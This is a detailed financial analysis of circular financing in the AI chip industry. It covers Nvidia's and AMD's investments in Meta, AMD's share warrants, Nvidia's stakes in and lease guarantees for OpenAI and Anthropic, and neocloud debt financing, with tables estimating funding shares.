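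The extension of supplier financing to Meta is a real change, but Meta's large reserves and the small discount on the Class A stock suggest that it could easily have found the $3 billion elsewhere and that the financing makes little difference to it. If even a hyperscaler now needed a supplier's help, the buildout would be in serious trouble.

According to Choe, critics of circular financing also say it raises the risk if AI proves less successful than investors expect. The stake adds little to the risk Nvidia already took by selling to Meta.

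Cape Fear Advisors, a financial newsletter, rejected the idea that circular financing is suspicious. It called such financing "ordinary" and gave the example of a trade receivable, the money a customer owes for goods already delivered. The newsletter ranks financing arrangements on a nine-rung "ladder" only by how complicated a route the money takes, from payment in cash at the bottom to elaborate financial structures at the top. Supplier purchases of customers' shares are on the seventh rung.

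Supplier financing is an ordinary practice and not always a trick, but it can still inflate sales. A company that gives too many financially weak customers time to pay, for example, will report revenue it may never collect. Owning a customer's shares adds another risk, because they can lose half their value even if the customer pays every invoice in full. Meta's ability to pay without Nvidia's help is stronger evidence against inflated demand than the fact that such financing is common.

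### How much of the revenue is independent?

In a comment that bears directly on Nvidia's accounts, Devon Coombs, who teaches finance at Santa Clara University, told MarketWatch that investors need to know how much revenue reflects "independent customer demand" and how much depends on investments by companies in the same ecosystem. Coombs still considered the offering a reasonable way for Meta to manage its AI investments.

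Nvidia's $3 billion investment in Meta could account for at most about 0.65% of Nvidia's annual revenue, which is about $463 billion at the pace of its latest quarter. This limit assumes that Meta spends all the money on Nvidia products within a year and would otherwise have bought none of them. The true share is almost certainly lower, because Meta could have paid for the chips with other money.

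However, Coombs's question covers more than direct investments by a single supplier, and even a small stake can make a customer's demand harder to judge. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia's web of AI bets*, Paulo Carvão of the Harvard Kennedy School said of Nvidia's investments in general that closer relationships make it harder to assess "true sustainable demand". In the same article, Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson preferred chip sales to Microsoft, which has paying customers of its own, to sales to a neocloud that is spending Nvidia's money.

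On that ranking, Meta is much closer to Microsoft than to a neocloud, but it uses most of its computing power itself. Microsoft, by contrast, rents computing power to other companies, so their willingness to pay is a check on how much it needs. AI already helps Meta sell advertising, but its chief financial officer, Susan Li, expects its newer AI businesses to begin adding revenue only in 2027, according to Almazora. Meta's demand for chips therefore does not depend on Nvidia's money, but it may not last.

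### Objections to the spending and objections to the funder

Much of the criticism that week was about AI spending and would have applied whoever had bought the 4.8 million Meta shares. Hoffman took the creation of Class C stock as a sign of Meta's "rapacious need for cash". TechSpot reported that Ken Griffin, founder of the investment firm Citadel, had said the week before that investors were "almost certainly" in an AI bubble. In Qian's roundup, the Financial Times presented the sale as the latest case of a big technology company turning to the capital markets to pay for AI, and CNBC stressed how much companies must invest to stay competitive. The passages Qian chose discuss the amount of spending but not the chip suppliers' purchases.

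Ralph Schackart, an analyst at the investment bank William Blair, also focused on Meta's spending, but defended it. He told clients that the sale gives Meta more flexibility and that Meta "will ultimately produce a profitable AI business", though progress might be uneven. He still expected investors to be wary of further fundraising, and they have good reason to be, because Meta has about $825 billion of leases and other commitments, according to Cape Fear Advisors, including $121.4 billion of contractual commitments due in 2027. The $97.5 billion raise would cover about 12% of the $825 billion, and Nvidia's $3 billion would cover less than half of 1%.

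The narrower objection, to the funder, is about whether Nvidia's revenue is a fair guide to demand and whether Nvidia is taking the same risk twice. Both questions would remain even if Meta's data centers proved to be an excellent investment. The two objections overlap in the worry that a supplier will encourage a customer to overspend, but Nvidia's tiny stake in Meta gives it little power to do so, and other investors put up most of the money. In Nishant's article, Dubravko Lakos-Bujas of J.P. Morgan described Wall Street as "underwriting the AI data center monetization case".

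The market's reaction to Alphabet's and Microsoft's results, published after the close on October 28, suggests that investors worried more about whether AI spending was bringing in revenue than about chip suppliers buying shares in their customers. Alphabet fell 10% in after-hours trading, according to McGeever, after its revenue missed expectations and its cash burn worsened. Microsoft, which is also spending heavily on AI, rose 6% after its cloud revenue beat forecasts. Neither move had anything to do with a chip supplier buying shares. Meta's results had raised the same doubt about spending a week earlier.

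## AMD's $1 billion purchase and the warrants it had given Meta

Eight months before investing in Meta, AMD gave Meta warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each, provided that Meta bought enough AMD chips. At $600 a share, the warrants would be worth $96 billion. They matter much more than the $1 billion purchase in judging whether AMD is paying for its own sales.

### The October announcement

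AMD announced its investment on October 27, in a release mostly about joint engineering. AMD said that Meta had installed and was testing its first Helios systems, and that AMD expected a broader deployment "in the near future" (Dina, *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta as its Helios racks start running*, 2026). Helios is a rack, a cabinet-sized computer with 72 of AMD's Instinct GPUs, and it competes with Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, described Helios as "now running at Meta", which is true of a rack being tested but suggests more progress than AMD reported. AMD had already said in July that Meta was testing workloads on Helios racks (AMD, *AAI 2026*, 2026).

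According to 杨 (2026), in *AMD 宣布向 Meta 投资 10 亿美元深化 AI 基础设施合作*, the release also said that AMD's EPYC CPUs help run Meta's Muse assistant and that the two companies are developing later CPUs together, including one called Verano. Meta already uses AMD's Instinct GPUs to train models and to rank and recommend posts, and it plans to deploy a version designed for its own workloads. The companies are also improving ROCm, AMD's software for programming its GPUs. Lilly (2026), in *AMD Bets $1 Billion On Meta*, also mentions networking equipment.

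At Meta's offering price of $625, $1 billion buys 1.6 million shares, less than 0.1% of the company. The purchase is a bigger commitment for AMD than Nvidia's $3 billion is for Nvidia. It equals 7.5% of AMD's third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, as reported by Blackwood (2026) in *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y*, while Nvidia's equals 2.6% of a quarter's sales. Meta could easily have done without AMD's money, since investors asked for about five times as many Class A shares as it was selling, according to a Bloomberg report that Dina cites.

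### What Meta agreed to buy in February

The February agreement covers up to 6 gigawatts of Instinct GPUs, measured by the electricity they need. That is more than the planned capacity of Hyperion, Meta's largest data center project. But Meta made a binding commitment only to the first gigawatt, according to AMD's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026).

On a conference call, AMD's chief financial officer, Jean Hu, said the company expected revenue of "significant double digit billions of dollars per gigawatt" (AMD, 2026). *Story Stocks®*, a market commentary from Briefing.com, estimates the whole agreement at $60 billion to $100 billion over five years. That is $10 billion to $17 billion per gigawatt, so the binding part is probably about a sixth of the headline figure.

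Meta (2026) described the deal as part of a "portfolio-based approach" that combines hardware from several suppliers with chips it designs itself. Having a second supplier helps a large buyer bargain with the first and makes it less vulnerable to a shortage.

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that AMD modeled the Meta deal on its October 2025 agreement with OpenAI, which also covered 6 gigawatts and 160 million shares. If Meta and OpenAI earned all their warrants, they would together own about 16% of AMD.

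### How Meta earns the shares

The warrants come in batches, or tranches. A tranche vests when Meta meets the conditions for earning it, but Meta must then meet further conditions before it can turn the warrants into shares.

1. **Deliveries.** The first tranche vests only after AMD has shipped the first gigawatt of GPUs. Later tranches follow as Meta buys more, and full vesting requires all 6 gigawatts.
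2. **AMD's share price.** Vesting also depends on the price reaching set thresholds, which rise to $600 for the final tranche.
3. **Technical and commercial conditions.** Meta must fulfill these before it can exercise a vested tranche. AMD did not spell them out in its report.
4. **Exercise.** Meta must use the warrants by February 23, 2031. It pays one cent per share, or $1.6 million for all 160 million, and can settle this by accepting slightly fewer shares instead of paying cash.

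Purchases by other companies count toward the first condition if the chips are solely for Meta's benefit. A cloud company could therefore raise the money to buy AMD chips and rent them to Meta, and the purchase would help Meta earn its warrants.

The deadline is tight. Shipments were due to begin in the second half of 2026, leaving about four and a half years to reach 6 gigawatts, an average of 1.3 gigawatts a year. If Meta builds more slowly, it could miss the last tranches.

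### What had vested after AMD passed $600

AMD's shares reached a record $613.31 on September 21, according to Insider Monkey's *AMD’s $1 Trillion Valuation Raises the Bar for its AI Ambitions*. Another article from the same site is headlined *AMD Crossed $600, So Does Meta Get 160 Million AMD Shares For Free Now?* (2026). Meta does not, because the share price is only one of the conditions for receiving them.

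Almost certainly, none of the warrants had vested by the end of October. AMD was describing its first Helios racks at Meta as still under test, and a gigawatt takes thousands of them (about 5,000 if each draws 200 kilowatts). AMD's sales figures also suggest this. Its data center business had third-quarter revenue of $8.5 billion from all customers and products, including CPUs, while a single gigawatt of GPUs should bring in at least $10 billion.

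AMD's shares have since fallen well below the final threshold of $600, closing at $504.80 on October 30 and $466.84 on November 2, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Reports Record $13.38 Billion Quarter as Options Trade Nears Expiry* (2026). AMD's report does not specify whether September's brief rise above $600 permanently met that condition or whether the shares must be that high again when Meta completes its purchases. The difference could be worth billions of dollars to Meta.

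### What the warrants could be worth

A fully earned warrant is worth nearly as much as an AMD share because its exercise price is almost zero. On the February call, Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya valued the stock AMD was giving away at roughly $30 billion, which implies a share price of about $188. By late November, Scott (2026), in *AMD (NASDAQ: AMD) Warrants Could Hand OpenAI And Meta $145 Billion In Stock*, put Meta's warrants at $72.6 billion.

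| | AMD share price | Value of 160 million shares |
|---|---|---|
| Arya's estimate, February 24 | about $188 | about $30 billion |
| Record, September 21 | $613.31 | $98.1 billion |
| Final vesting threshold | $600 | $96.0 billion |
| October 30 | $504.80 | $80.8 billion |
| November 2 | $466.84 | $74.7 billion |
| Scott's estimate, late November | about $454 | $72.6 billion |

The $96 billion is 96 times AMD's investment in Meta, but it is the most the warrants could be worth at that share price. To earn all of them, Meta must buy all 6 gigawatts and meet the technical and commercial conditions, both before the deadline. If it stops after the first gigawatt, which it is committed to buy, it earns only the first tranche. The warrants' value has no upper limit, and at $800 a share the full set would be worth $128 billion.

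The final tranche of Meta's warrants vests only if AMD's shares reach $600, so Scott's $72.6 billion figure assumes either that September's peak permanently met that condition or that the shares will recover. Arya's $30 billion figure has the same weakness, because Meta could not have earned all the warrants at $188 a share.

### How the warrants reduce AMD's revenue

AMD must deduct the value of Meta's warrants from its revenue. Suppliers normally estimate the value of such warrants on the day they grant them and deduct it as they deliver the goods.

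Suppose Meta pays $80 billion, the middle of the estimated range, for the full 6 gigawatts, and the warrants were worth $20 billion when AMD granted them. That is less than Arya's $30 billion because a value set at the grant date must allow for the chance that AMD's shares never reach the thresholds. AMD would collect $80 billion in cash but report only $60 billion of revenue. It would record the other $20 billion as if Meta had paid it for the warrants.

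A warrant makes reported sales smaller than the cash coming in, so it can't inflate them in the way critics of circular financing fear.

But the deduction can be much smaller than what the warrants eventually cost. If AMD's shares are at $600 when Meta exercises, AMD will have issued stock worth $96 billion while taking only $20 billion off revenue in the example. The other $76 billion never appears as a cost of the sale, but AMD's shareholders bear it because their stake in the company shrinks.

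AMD's *Form 10-Q* (2026) shows 1,632 million shares outstanding in July, so issuing 160 million more would cut each existing stake, and earnings per share, by about 9%. AMD had not yet included any of these new shares in its earnings per share for the quarter ending June 27. Its diluted share count, which allows for stock that a company may have to issue, added only shares from employee plans.

Investors have begun to ask about these effects. Eastmoney's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026) lists the accounting for customer warrants among the main topics of AMD's November 3 earnings call. Hu said in February that the Meta deal would add to AMD's non-GAAP earnings per share, which leaves out costs the company chooses to exclude. That is less reassuring if AMD excludes the cost of the warrants.

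### A discount or a payment for demand?

AMD needs to offer customers something that Nvidia does not. Its quarterly revenue is about an eighth of Nvidia's, and a company that switches to AMD must adapt its software and risk using a new rack system. A discount can compensate for this, and paying it in shares saves AMD's cash. AMD may also gain more than Meta's orders, because ABI Research, a technology analysis firm, expects improvements to ROCm made for Meta to be largely transferable to other customers.

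AMD has since made other large deals, including agreements listed in its newsroom to supply Microsoft and to supply Anthropic with up to 2 gigawatts of GPUs. These deals fit Su's argument that a customer like Meta helps establish AMD's products, though a general shortage of AI chips would also lead buyers to the second-largest supplier.

In February, Arya estimated that AMD would earn $30 billion to $35 billion of net income from the deal in return for $30 billion of stock, which he said "seems like an even swap". He asked why AMD had to give up 10% of its equity if its product was good. Su replied that the deal was very favorable to AMD's earnings and that few customers operated on Meta's scale.

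Investors initially sided with Su. AMD's shares rose more than 9% before the market opened, according to Fortune (2026). At Arya's implied price, that rise added about $28 billion to the company's value. Shareholders already knew about the warrants, so they apparently thought the deal was worth much more than it cost.

Arya's comparison also leaves out that AMD's share price must reach $600 before the company gives up all the stock. A rise to that price from $188 would make AMD's existing shares worth about $670 billion more. If the Meta agreement were responsible for more than roughly a seventh of that gain, the other shareholders would come out ahead even after giving up $96 billion in stock. Nobody can say how much of the gain to credit to the agreement, since AMD's CPU business and the wider enthusiasm for AI also lifted the stock.

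Timothy Arcuri of the bank UBS asked whether Meta would have made the purchase without the warrants, which is the more relevant question for judging demand. Su said the new GPUs "would have done well" without the agreement but did not say how many Meta would have bought. If she is right, AMD gave a discount on some chips it could have sold at full price.

Meta already had hundreds of megawatts of AMD's earlier Instinct GPUs, and it was going to buy many more AI chips from some supplier. For the first gigawatts, the warrants are therefore better explained as a discount. They probably moved orders from Nvidia to AMD much more than they increased Meta's total purchases.

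The warrants look more like a payment to Meta in the later stages if AMD's share price is high. If the last tranche contains a sixth of the warrants, or about 27 million shares, it would be worth $16 billion at $600 a share. The last gigawatt of GPUs might cost Meta $10 billion to $17 billion. The GPUs would then be almost free, and Meta would have a reason to take them even if it had little use for them.

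Meta would still have to house and power those GPUs, which Van Nieuwerburgh estimates would cost about $14 billion per gigawatt for a training campus. That cost would discourage Meta from buying chips only to collect the shares. The warrants could more easily lead Meta to buy chips earlier than it had planned, or to stay with AMD when Nvidia's chips were better. The incentive is also strongest when AMD's shares are expensive, which is likely to be when enthusiasm for AI is high and companies are already most inclined to overbuild.

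### Who pays and who bears the risk

The warrants work more like a rebate than financing, because Meta has to pay for the chips before it receives any AMD stock. Filings Digest (2026), a newsletter about company filings, calls them "vendor financing as equity", but they did nothing for Meta's cash shortfall in 2026. Meta could later sell the AMD shares to buy more chips, but that cash would come from the investors who bought the shares.

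| | AMD buys Meta's shares | AMD gives Meta warrants |
|---|---|---|
| What Meta receives | Cash | AMD shares |
| Must Meta buy chips first? | No stated condition | Yes |
| Who pays | AMD, from its cash | AMD's shareholders, through smaller stakes |
| Meta's share price falls | AMD loses money | No direct effect |
| AMD's share price falls | No direct effect | Meta's discount shrinks, and some warrants may not vest |
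| Meta stops buying AMD chips | AMD still owns the shares | The remaining warrants do not vest |
| AMD's reported revenue | Unchanged if AMD pays the market price | Reduced |

If the AI boom ends, the warrants protect AMD better than the share purchase does. AMD's Meta shares would probably lose value just as Meta cut its chip orders. Under the warrants, AMD would owe Meta nothing for chips Meta had not bought, and any shares it issued would be worth less. Meta would carry more of the risk, because it may have chosen AMD's chips partly for the discount the warrants offered, which would have largely disappeared.

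AMD has also guaranteed some of its partners' data center leases, a commitment that would become more expensive in a slump. By June the guarantees covered up to $4.1 billion of leases, some lasting as long as 15 years.

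## Nvidia's investments in OpenAI and Anthropic

Meta could have bought its chips without help from Nvidia or AMD. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have much less money of their own to build with. OpenAI's revenue was about $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to a report by The Information cited in Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. At that pace, its annual revenue would be about $23 billion, little more than half of what Van Nieuwerburgh estimates a one-gigawatt training campus costs. Meta's operations generate enough cash in a year to pay for three such campuses.

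Nvidia has bought shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, but the money usually has to go through a cloud company before it can come back to Nvidia as chip sales.

### The $100 billion plan

On September 22, 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent, which outlines a proposed deal but usually doesn't oblige either company to pay. OpenAI planned to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, starting in the second half of 2026, and Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion "progressively as each gigawatt is deployed" (OpenAI, 2025). Outlook Business' *Nvidia-OpenAI $100Bn Partnership* reported that the first $10 billion was to come upfront, and noted concern that Nvidia would become both OpenAI's supplier and a major financial backer.

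The charge of circular financing fits Nvidia's plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI much better than it fits the Meta stake. OpenAI could collect the full amount only by installing 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's equipment, while Nvidia stated no conditions for its Meta investment.

Even so, Nvidia would not have paid for most of the project. Its planned investment works out to $10 billion per gigawatt, and by Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, a gigawatt costs about $41 billion, including $27 billion of equipment. The investment would have covered 37% of the cost of Nvidia's equipment if Nvidia supplied all of the equipment, and 46% if it supplied four fifths. OpenAI and its partners would have needed another $31 billion per gigawatt from other sources.

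The plan was attractive to Nvidia because its gross margin is about 75%. Equipment that sells for $27 billion costs it less than $7 billion to make. For each gigawatt, Nvidia would invest $10 billion and still come out about $10 billion ahead, even if its OpenAI shares became worthless. This assumes OpenAI would not have bought the equipment without the investment.

Paying in stages gave Nvidia some protection. If other investors and lenders refused to pay for the rest of a gigawatt, OpenAI could not deploy it and Nvidia would not owe the next installment.

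### What Nvidia had paid by late 2026

*Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026) confirms that Nvidia has invested in OpenAI since then. The quarterly report that Nvidia (2026) filed in August combines its stakes in private companies into one total, but that total shows that Nvidia had not invested most of the $100 billion.

On July 26, Nvidia valued its shares in private companies at $47.9 billion. About $9 billion of this was net paper gains, so the shares had cost roughly $39 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private, but Nvidia also owned shares in many other private companies, so it had paid the two laboratories less than $39 billion in total. If it had already paid Anthropic the $10 billion discussed below, it had paid OpenAI at most about $29 billion.

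Nvidia bought another $15.7 billion of shares in the three months to October 25, judging by the difference between its nine-month and six-month totals. Even if that money and all its earlier share purchases had gone to OpenAI, Nvidia would have paid about $55 billion, little more than half of the 2025 figure.

The rest of the $100 billion had not become a binding commitment either. In July, Nvidia had $25 billion in outstanding commitments to buy shares in AI laboratories, infrastructure financiers and other private companies. It expected to pay $18 billion by the end of January 2027 and only $7 billion in later years. A binding commitment to fund 10 gigawatts of data centers as OpenAI built them would have made the later figure much larger.

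### Guaranteeing OpenAI's rent

In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee part of OpenAI's lease and power payments at a campus in Pike County, Ohio, owned by the developer SB Energy. The guarantee is now Nvidia's largest known commitment to OpenAI. The leases cover 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment and run for 20 years. Nvidia pays only if OpenAI defaults in specified ways, and its total liability is capped at $105 billion.

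In return, the campus will use Nvidia's AI systems exclusively, with limited exceptions. At $27 billion per gigawatt, the equipment would cost about $115 billion, though some of that would go to other suppliers. Nvidia may choose to support another 3.8 gigawatts later, which would bring the campus to about 8 gigawatts, close to the size of the 2025 plan.

The guarantee may matter more than the shares, even though its funding share is zero. A landlord who builds for a tenant with a weak credit rating needs to know who will pay the rent in year 15. Spread evenly over 20 years, $105 billion is $5.25 billion a year, nearly a quarter of OpenAI's annualized revenue in early 2026. The guarantee ends early if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating, which strongly suggests that OpenAI's current credit is the reason for it.

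Nvidia's explanation supports this reading. In its report, Nvidia says AI laboratories and specialist cloud companies have strong demand for computing power but lack "investment-grade financing capacity". It expects large cloud companies to keep securing land, power and buildings "independently". Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts in November that Nvidia examines a customer's strength and plans closely before helping to finance its data centers, according to Osmonbekov. A careful lender would do the same, but Nvidia also sells the equipment.

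The guarantee cannot have inflated Nvidia's sales in 2026. Each part of it takes effect when a lease begins, and Nvidia expects the first building to be ready in its 2029 fiscal year, which starts in early 2028. Any demand the guarantee creates will appear in later years' sales.

### OpenAI's funding share

OpenAI's cash funding share is hard to calculate because both halves of the ratio are uncertain. Nvidia estimates that "one AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by renting from the chipmaker's cloud customers. That company is very probably OpenAI, which describes itself in those words, but Nvidia gives no percentage.

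The table below uses several assumed values for the six months to July 26, when Nvidia's revenue was $177.8 billion. Chips that cloud companies bought to serve OpenAI are counted as OpenAI's spending. The highest investment shown, $30 billion, is close to the maximum possible, because Nvidia added a net $31.0 billion to all its private holdings in that period.

| OpenAI's part of Nvidia's revenue | Chip purchases | Funding share if Nvidia paid $10 billion | If it paid $20 billion | If it paid $30 billion |
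|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $8.9 billion | 112% | 225% | 337% |
| 10% | $17.8 billion | 56% | 112% | 169% |
| 20% | $35.6 billion | 28% | 56% | 84% |

A share above 100% means Nvidia invested more in those six months than the chips cost, leaving OpenAI with money for later purchases or other expenses. The higher figures exaggerate OpenAI's dependence because six months is a short period for an investment that may last several years. Still, every figure in the table is higher than the 5% to 21% estimated for Meta.

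### Nvidia's $10 billion plan for Anthropic

Nvidia and Microsoft announced a combined investment of $15 billion in Anthropic on November 18, 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic lands $15 billion investment from Microsoft, Nvidia* (2025). Nvidia committed up to $10 billion and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud business, Azure. Outlook Business' *Anthropic to Draw $15 Bn from Microsoft, Nvidia* called the deal an example of "circular" AI economics.

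Nvidia announced the next day that Anthropic would run and scale on its infrastructure for the first time, starting with one gigawatt. Nvidia's $10 billion investment for that gigawatt matches the rate in the OpenAI plan, so its funding share would again be 37% if it supplied all the equipment.

In February 2026, Anthropic raised $30 billion in a round led by Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC and the investment firm Coatue, with Nvidia and Microsoft taking part, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic raises $30 billion, pushing valuation to $380 billion*. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* says the round included only "a portion" of what Nvidia and Microsoft had promised. Nvidia may have paid the rest of its share since.

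| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Announced plan | Up to $100 billion of shares, September 2025 | Up to $10 billion of shares, November 2025 |
| Binding commitments | Guarantees of up to $105 billion, August 2026; possibly some of Nvidia's $25 billion in share commitments | Possibly some of the same $25 billion |
| Cash paid by July 26, 2026 | At most $39 billion, and $29 billion if Anthropic had received its full $10 billion | Part of the February round, and at most $10 billion under the plan |

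### Following the money through the clouds

Anthropic published its computing contracts in the filing for its stock market listing. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, the company had agreed to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing and must pay for much of it even if it goes unused. Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet and SpaceX's AI division account for at least $389.9 billion of this. The rest includes deals with the neoclouds Nscale and Lambda.

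*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that an amended version of the filing gives minimum payments for three of the four large suppliers. Subtracting these minimums from Kahn's total leaves about $114 billion for SpaceX, a rough figure because the two totals come from different versions of the filing.

| Cloud company | Anthropic's commitment | Main chips |
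|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | Google's TPUs |
| SpaceX | about $114 billion | Nvidia |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | Amazon's Trainium |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | Nvidia |

Nvidia benefits much less from Anthropic's spending with Google and Amazon than from its spending with Microsoft, because Google and Amazon design their own AI chips. Anthropic's payments to SpaceX are uncertain because either company can leave the contract for SpaceX's Nvidia-powered Colossus data center with 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital.

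If Anthropic spent Nvidia's $10 billion in proportion to these four commitments, about $5.9 billion would go to Google and Amazon and $4.1 billion to SpaceX and Microsoft. The rent SpaceX and Microsoft receive also has to cover buildings, electricity, staff and profit. If they spent half of it on Nvidia's equipment, about $2 billion would return to Nvidia.

Another method is to match Nvidia's investment with the gigawatt announced alongside it. By that method, the whole $10 billion returns to Nvidia, along with about $17 billion from other sources. Neither method is wrong, because Anthropic pools its money and no one can trace a particular dollar to a particular bill. Spreading the investment over all four contracts also lowers the share of spending that Nvidia funds. If half of Anthropic's $159 billion in commitments to Microsoft and SpaceX pays for Nvidia equipment, $10 billion is about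 13% of that equipment spending.

A cloud company normally buys the chips first, using its own money or a loan, and then recovers the cost from years of rent. Nvidia can therefore record the sale before Anthropic has paid for much of the computing. The cloud company orders the chips because Anthropic has signed a long contract, and Nvidia's investment makes Anthropic's commitment more credible.

Anthropic plans to set up its own data centers, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). If Anthropic buys Nvidia systems for them itself, Nvidia will be investing in a company that pays it directly for chips rather than through a cloud company.

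### Amazon, Google and Broadcom

Nvidia is not the largest investor among Anthropic's suppliers. Amazon invested $8 billion, a stake worth about $74 billion on paper by 2026, according to Fortune (2026). It invested another $5 billion in April and may invest up to $20 billion more. Google committed $40 billion in 2026, of which $10 billion was cash and $30 billion depends on milestones.

Both companies invest in Anthropic, rent it computing power and design the chips that do much of the computing. The money they invest can come back to them in a single payment from Anthropic. The table compares each company's investment with the minimum Anthropic owes it.

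| | Paid | Still conditional | Anthropic's minimum commitment | Funding share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $13 billion | Up to $20 billion | $110.0 billion | 12% to 30% |
| Google | $10 billion | Up to $30 billion | $121.3 billion | 8% to 33% |

The lower figures count only the cash already paid, and the higher ones assume Anthropic meets every condition. Amazon's first $8 billion helped pay for computing Anthropic has already used, so Amazon's share of the future bill is somewhat lower than the table suggests. Google's row leaves out its smaller investments before 2026.

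*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie its $30 billion to Anthropic's revenue, while Amazon's funding depends on units of computing capacity. Google's condition protects better against circular demand because Anthropic must first find customers. Amazon's resembles the 2025 OpenAI plan, in which OpenAI would get more of the supplier's money as it used more of the supplier's equipment. Anthropic redacted the targets, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding they are.

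The two investors get their influence from the computing contracts and gain little formal control. Amazon's stake cannot exceed 12%, and Anthropic's strategic partners mostly hold nonvoting shares.

Broadcom, which works with Google on TPUs, goes further. In March 2026, it agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes, a form of debt, instead of cash for the chips it leases to an Anthropic subsidiary. Anthropic cannot use the notes for anything else. Broadcom therefore funds 100% of any rent paid entirely in notes.

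The notes normally carry 9% annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter instead of collecting in cash. If Anthropic deferred $1 billion of rent for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion. That is expensive borrowing for a company with Anthropic's reserves, which suggests it wanted the option of keeping its cash more than it needed the loan. Broadcom receives no cash for the deferred chip rent until Anthropic repays the notes.

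### The case that the laboratories depend on suppliers

Unlike Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI, and they have promised to pay for computing capacity years before they know how much of it customers will want.

At the end of June, Anthropic's customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, Kahn reports, compared with the $475 billion that Anthropic had promised to cloud companies. Anthropic's commitments come to as much as $750 billion when chip leases are included. Most of its customers pay by usage and can cut back or leave with little notice.

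Suppliers may provide $92 billion of that, about 12% of the total, through Amazon's and Google's conditional investments and Broadcom's notes. Anthropic's planned stock market listing would raise less, $56 billion to $62.5 billion before fees. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, the company proposed to sell 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each.

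Suppliers' money also mattered more in the past than its share of today's funding suggests. At the start of 2025, Anthropic's annualized revenue was only about $1 billion, so Amazon's first $8 billion equaled about eight years of sales at that rate. Without it, Anthropic might have grown more slowly and attracted fewer later investors. OpenAI still needs Nvidia to guarantee its Ohio leases because its own credit is too weak.

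### The case that they would have bought the chips anyway

Customers now pay for much of Anthropic's computing. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, fourteen times as much as a year earlier. It spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research, a total of $12.1 billion. Customers therefore paid Anthropic more than enough to cover its computing bill, and in six months they gave it 1.6 times as much as Nvidia had promised to invest altogether. (Anthropic puts its revenue at more than twice its spending on computing infrastructure. The first-half figures give a ratio of only 1.35, so it must be using a later period or a narrower measure of costs.)

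A little of this revenue may also be circular, because Microsoft, which offers Claude in its Copilot assistant and through Azure, is Anthropic's customer as well as its supplier and shareholder. But $13.1 billion of the first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, and they have no reason to spend more to support Nvidia's sales.

Anthropic has also spent little of its investors' money. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, and its cash flow in the first half was positive. Suppliers had provided about $38 billion of the $141 billion, or 27%, assuming Nvidia and Microsoft had paid their full $15 billion. The $38 billion again excludes Google's investments before 2026. Without that money, and with the same spending, Anthropic would still have had about $93 billion, more than enough for the first gigawatt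 of Nvidia systems.

Nvidia's investment therefore probably did more to change which chips Anthropic used than how many. Anthropic said in February that it runs work on Trainium, TPUs or Nvidia's GPUs, depending on which chip suits the work best. Nvidia had reason to worry about losing a fast-growing AI lab to Google and Amazon.

OpenAI has also raised money from investors other than Nvidia. It raised $122 billion in March 2026, and Nvidia's cash payments by late July could have made up at most about a quarter of that. Some of the rest was also tied to suppliers. Microsoft, for instance, owns a large stake in OpenAI and rents it computing power. Because OpenAI is private, outsiders cannot compare its revenue with its computing costs, as they can for Anthropic.

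OpenAI and Anthropic also bought during a shortage. Nvidia reported supply constraints in August, as it began shipping Vera Rubin. If either company's cloud suppliers had ordered fewer chips in 2026, other customers would probably have bought many of the chips, leaving Nvidia's revenue that year about the same.

The case is persuasive for Anthropic's purchases in 2026 and weaker for later years. If Anthropic uses all of its $131 billion, raises $60 billion from its listing and receives the full $92 billion from suppliers, it would still need $467 billion to meet its $750 billion in commitments. At twice its first-half revenue, or about $33 billion a year, covering that gap would take all of its revenue for 14 years. Its sales have been growing fast enough to make the contracts plausible, but if growth slows sharply, Anthropic will need either more outside capital or easier terms from the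 companies that sell it computing.

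## Nvidia's stakes in and guarantees for neoclouds

OpenAI and Anthropic rent some of their computing from neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Nscale. Neoclouds depend on borrowed money far more than Meta does, and Nvidia helps them borrow. In October 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* called Nvidia "something of a central bank" for the companies that widen the market for its chips beyond the technology giants.

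### How a neocloud pays for its chips

A neocloud usually starts by signing a customer to a multi-year contract. It then leases a building with enough electricity, borrows most of the price of the chips, buys them and rents them out. The lender takes the chips as collateral and often has first claim on the customer's payments.

Suppose a neocloud buys 100,000 chips for $5 billion and borrows $4 billion of that for five years at 10% interest. If it rents out each chip all year for $3 an hour, its annual revenue is about $2.6 billion. Loan payments take $1.1 billion, and the building, electricity and staff might cost another $0.9 billion, which leaves almost $0.7 billion. If the rent falls to $2, revenue drops to less than $1.8 billion and the neocloud is about $0.2 billion short.

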